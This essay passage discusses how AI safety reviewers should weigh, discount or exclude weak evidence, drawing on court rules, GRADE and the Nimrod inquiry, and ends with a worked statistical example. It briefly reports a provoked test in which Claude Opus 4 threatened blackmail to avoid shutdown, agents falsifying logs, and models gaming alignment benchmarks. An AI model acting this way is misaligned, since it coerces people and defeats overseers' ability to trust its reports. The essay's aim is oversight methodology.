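Even alarms raised in good faith can be mostly false when the danger is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that weak evidence leads to alarms about 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. There will be 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so more than nine in ten will be false. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a day of testing, but not if each leads to a six-month halt.

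False or exaggerated alarms also make people less willing to listen. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had deliberately and repeatedly tried to provoke blackmail. AISI later criticised this field for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time, took the criticism to show that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines".

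The researchers replied that extreme demonstrations help to identify real dangers. That is a fair defence of treating the result as a reason to investigate, because it shows that the model can behave this way under certain conditions. But the result cannot be used to estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

The rule can also penalize developers for searching. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more worrying items than one that searches none, and if every item counts against the company that found it, the one that didn't search will be judged more favorably. Reviewers therefore have to treat a failure to search as a gap in the developer's case.

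These objections are mostly about how strongly to react, so the reviewer can answer them by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A specific but unchecked report justifies asking for records or running a test. As with forecasts, a plausible reason is enough for a precaution that is easy to take and reverse, but burdensome, lasting restrictions need more support, unless the developer was already required to prove safety and has failed to do so. Each alarm should also lapse on a set date if nobody has produced supporting evidence by then, unless the developer holds the relevant records and will not share them.

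A stricter reading of the rule gives weak reassuring evidence no weight. That one kind of error does more harm than the other justifies demanding more evidence before lifting safeguards, but it does not justify this stricter reading, because several weak items could in principle add up to enough. Four independent items that each favoured safety by a factor of three would together favour it by a factor of 81. Whether to ignore such items altogether depends on a more general dispute.

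### Exclude or discount?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in the 1940s for the principle of total evidence, which says that anyone judging how probable something is should use all the evidence they have. In support of this principle, I. J. Good later proved that, for someone who reasons correctly, looking at more evidence before a decision can never make the expected outcome worse if looking at it uses no resources. On this view, a reviewer should never exclude anything, but should give poor evidence a small weight and worthless evidence a weight of zero.

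Good's proof assumes that the reasoner gives each item of evidence its proper weight. People often don't, and small errors multiply. Suppose a file contains ten independent items, each of which should shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 1.1. Together they should shift the odds by a factor of about 2.6. If the reviewer is a little too generous and gives each item a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 58. A reviewer who excluded all ten would be much closer to the correct odds. But if 1.5 was the right factor, excluding them would discard strong evidence.

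The proof also treats the evidence as fixed, but the people who produce it adapt to what reviewers accept. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) gives an example from American courts, quoting a judge's account of a survey. In it, 84% of lawyers said that how firmly an expert supported their side was important in choosing one, and 64% of experts thought that being willing to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Capra, a law professor closely involved in drafting the amendment, found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases he collected.

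#### How courts exclude evidence

*Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires the side offering an expert to persuade the judge that the testimony probably meets four conditions before the jury may hear it. The testimony must help the court decide the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

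Much of this was already the law, but many courts had admitted expert testimony with a thin factual basis or a badly applied method and left the jury to weigh those flaws. The amendment, which took effect on December 1, 2023, makes clear that a sufficient factual basis and a properly applied method are conditions for admitting the testimony. According to the accompanying note, jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the method allows.

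According to Capra, the drafting committee also considered explicitly banning overstatement, but feared endless quarrels over wording, such as whether "definitely" was too strong in a statement about who caused a car crash. It instead asked judges to check whether the opinion itself reflects a reliable use of the method.

A safety reviewer can also use that last check. Sixty clean runs on one simulated network might be a good measurement, but the conclusion "M poses no serious cyber risk" goes far beyond it, so the reviewer can strike out the conclusion and keep the measurement.

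Hearsay is a statement made outside the court hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. They may still admit the same statement for another purpose, such as explaining why someone who heard it acted as they did. This is similar to using an outsider's claim about a model as a reason to run a test, but not as proof of what the test would find.

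The hearsay rule has many exceptions, including one for records that a business keeps routinely and one for certain statements against the speaker's own interest. Similar exceptions make sense for AI. A log recorded automatically by a system is usually better evidence than a summary someone wrote for the reviewer, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with falsifying their logs.

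In court, a judge screens the evidence before the jury hears it, but a safety reviewer usually both screens and weighs the evidence, and can't forget an item after excluding it. Exclusion therefore protects the executives and members of the public who read the finding more than it protects the reviewer. Having one person screen the items and another weigh those that remain could protect the reviewer as well.

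#### How medicine downgrades it

Medicine mostly discounts. GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use, rates how certain the evidence is for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five reasons:

- the studies have a risk of bias;
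- their results are inconsistent;
- they are indirect, because they concern different patients, treatments or outcomes;
- they are imprecise, usually because they are small;
- other studies probably went unpublished.

A panel can also raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large.

A reviewer who borrowed this system might start M's 60 runs at high certainty. If too many runs turned out to be broken, the reviewer would lower the rating one level for imprecision, leaving moderate certainty about the test network. For a claim about real networks, the reviewer would lower it another level, to low, because a simulated network is only indirect evidence. Runs that the developer never reported would correspond to unpublished studies.

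Under GRADE, panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. They can occasionally make a strong recommendation while still rating the evidence as low-certainty, for instance when a treatment might save a patient who would otherwise probably die. Adding safeguards in response to weak evidence of danger is similar.

Discounting flawed evidence keeps more information than excluding it, and readers can see why the rating fell. But the panel still has to judge how serious each fault is, and two panels may disagree. GRADE also assumes a fairly mature science with established methods. Medical reviewers still exclude some material, because they usually decide in advance which kinds of study to include.

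#### Which to use

Strict exclusion would cause the most trouble for claims about loss of control, where there are no settled methods. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If reviewers excluded all evidence produced without an established method, very little would remain, and every developer would get the same verdict whether it had investigated carefully or not at all.

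Discounting evidence therefore seems better where no good method exists yet, as long as the reviewer publishes the reason for each discount. Excluding it is better where a good method exists and the developer could have used it. For example, a developer who can count clean runs should not get credit for a staff survey on the same question. Either way, the reviewer should list any excluded items with the reasons, so that another reviewer can put them back and see whether the finding changes.

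### The Nimrod safety case

Neither approach works if a label has no consequences. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most probable cause was fuel touching a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

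The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had done the third. According to the review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft had both labels, which were accurate because nobody had properly assessed it. But at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open.

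The Ministry's team signed off on the work without reading the reports carefully. It later moved the fatal hazard from "Open" to "Tolerable" on a basis the inquiry called manifestly inadequate. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had also missed a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. One incident was not enough to establish how likely a fire was across the fleet, but it was a good reason to examine the ducts.

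*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists broader faults in military safety cases. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that people would not start by assuming safety. The Ministry rejected the idea.

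An AI reviewer should establish whether the conclusion depends on each open item. If it does, nobody should be able to sign until someone has closed the item. Closing it should require a stated reason and either new evidence or a change to the system. The first page should show the number of open items so that the person signing sees it.

### A worked file

Suppose the developer of M claims that version 2.1 takes over a network like its test range in fewer than 5% of attempts. The developer reports 60 runs and no successes. The formula for clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9%, just under the claimed 5%.

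The reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that in 12 runs a faulty tool returned an error for every command M issued. M could not have succeeded in those runs however capable it was, so they are not evidence for or against its capability. Excluding them and discounting them properly give the same result, because their proper weight is zero.

That leaves 0 successes in 48 runs and an upper bound of 6.1%, so the claim fails. The developer needed at least 59 clean runs and had planned 60, so it could lose only one. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would produce no successes in 48 runs about 8.5% of the time, more than the 5% the standard allows.

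Before dropping the 12 runs, the reviewer should check when the tool broke. In this file, the tool failed from the first command. If it had failed only after M got deep into the network, the 12 runs might have been those where M was closest to succeeding. The remaining 48 would then make M look less capable than it is, and the reviewer could not rely on the 6.1% either.

The file contains four other items.

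| Item | What is wrong with it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| A log of 4,000 staff sessions in which M never took over a network | It has no dates, model version or exporter's name, and few of the staff were trying to attack anything | Excludes it as support for the claim, asks for the missing details, and searches it for signs of danger |
| A survey in which 18 of 20 engineers call a takeover "unlikely" | "Unlikely" could mean 1% or 40%, and the developer could have measured the rate instead | Excludes it, and asks the other two engineers what they have seen |
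| A security company's statement that M took over a client's defended network | The company has published no records and sells protection against such attacks | Treats it as a reason to look further, asks for the records, and tries the same method on the range |
| A forecast that new tools will not raise M's success rate to 5% within six months | Nobody can observe this yet | Labels it as an assumption, and makes any approval depend on monthly checks |

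Nobody has verified the log or the company's statement, but the reviewer treats them differently. The log supports the claim only if it is complete, while the statement matters if even one success it reports is real. The reviewer still should not record that success as one in 49 attempts, because it didn't come from the same test and nobody knows how many attempts the company made.

The finding could read:

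> The developer has not established that version 2.1 of M takes over its test network in fewer than 5% of attempts. M failed in all 48 valid runs, which supports an upper limit of 6.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. We excluded 12 runs because a faulty tool prevented M from acting, and we excluded the staff log and the survey for the reasons in the table. We also have not found that M's success rate is 5% or higher. A security company reports that M took over a defended network. We have asked for its records and will decide what to make of the report by March 15. The current safeguards should stay until the developer has completed at least 11 more valid runs without a success and we have dealt with the security company's report. Any approval after that should depend on monthly checks with the best public tools.

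The developer could instead claim that M succeeds in fewer than 6.1% of attempts, which the evidence supports. This weaker claim is useful only if 6.1% is also low enough to support the decision. If the developer had a good reason for choosing 5%, it can't raise the limit just because the result didn't meet it.

#### Adding runs after seeing the results

Statisticians warn against adding data after looking at the results, because a developer that can keep testing until it gets a favourable result eventually will. The 11 extra runs are an exception, provided that M must fail all 59 runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 59 only 4.8% of the time, whether the developer did the runs in one batch or two. The 11 runs alone would be weak evidence, since the same model would fail all of them 57% of the time.

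If M succeeds once in the extra runs, it no longer meets the 5% standard, because one success in 59 gives an upper bound of about 7.8%. The developer might then ask for 34 more runs, since one success in 93 would also meet the standard. That would be fine if it had planned from the start to do 93 runs and allow one success. But suppose the developer passes M after 59 clean runs and extends the test to 93 only if there has been one success. A model with a true success rate of 5% then has about a 7.5% chance of passing. If the developer instead discards a first batch containing any success and runs a second batch of 59, the chance is about 9.5%.

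Before the extra runs begin, the developer should therefore write down how many it will do, what counts as a broken run, and what happens if M succeeds. Someone who has not seen the outcomes should decide which runs are broken. If the developer may want to extend the test, it should choose a sequential method in advance.

The extra runs also have to match the original ones. If the developer only fixes the fault, it can add the extra runs to the 48. If it replaces the tool with a better one, M may be more capable than in the earlier runs, so the developer has to start again with at least 59 runs.
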